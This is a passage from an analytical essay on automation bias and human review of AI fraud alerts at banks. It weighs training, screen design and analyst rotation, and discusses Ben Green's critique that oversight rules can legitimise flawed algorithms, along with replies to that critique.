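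There is some evidence that training helps, but little of it isolates the effect of a course. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that a higher level of training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09) in a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, but cautions that the sample was small. In the Dratsch experiment, wrong suggestions affected very experienced radiologists less than beginners, but the experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell by almost half.

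Training may work better if analysts encounter the model's mistakes early. Dratsch and colleagues built their participants' trust with ten correct suggestions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. A bank could start new analysts on old alerts that include many convincing false ones.

General warnings about automation bias are probably less effective than changes to the review screen, because an analyst who knows about the bias still has to use a screen that makes it hard to refuse a freeze. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises this approach for neglecting the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

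The case for rotating analysts between tasks is less direct. Earlier research reviewed by Romeo and Conti found that mental overload makes people less likely to check a system, so rotation might help if the new task is less demanding, but might achieve nothing if it is just as difficult. Frequent moves would also prevent analysts from developing expertise. A bank can try rotation with part of the team and compare how the two groups handle planted cases at the end of a shift.

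### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, yet their presence makes an algorithm seem safe. This helps agencies justify using a flawed algorithm. If it harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green has since added that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

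A bank would probably not let a model freeze accounts automatically if 62.5% of its alerts were false, but it might accept that model if analysts had to approve each freeze. Accepting it is reasonable if the analysts reject 90% of the false alerts, but if they reject only 2%, the review has mainly served to get a bad system approved. Sele and Chugunova found that people used an algorithm more but decided less accurately when they could adjust it, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

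People sometimes do catch errors. In a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff at a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers had information about the families besides the score. A fraud analyst with access to the whole file is in a similar position, unlike one who sees only a name and a score.

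Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and may lack competence or have harmful incentives. But he treats this as a problem that institutions can be designed to handle, much as democracies limit officials' power because some will abuse it. In a fraud team, blind second reviews and planted test cases would help guard against unreliable reviewers, since neither depends on trusting a particular analyst.

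Another reply is that a weak review may still be better than none. Showing that analysts miss most false alerts does not show that customers would be better off without them. But this only partly answers Green, who does not propose full automation. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before they adopt the system.

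Public approval suits a benefits agency better than a bank, because a bank cannot publish the details of its fraud controls without helping thieves. The demand for evidence applies equally to both. Before a bank relies on its analysts to compensate for an imprecise model, it can test them on planted alerts for a few weeks, and the bank's supervisor can ask for the results.
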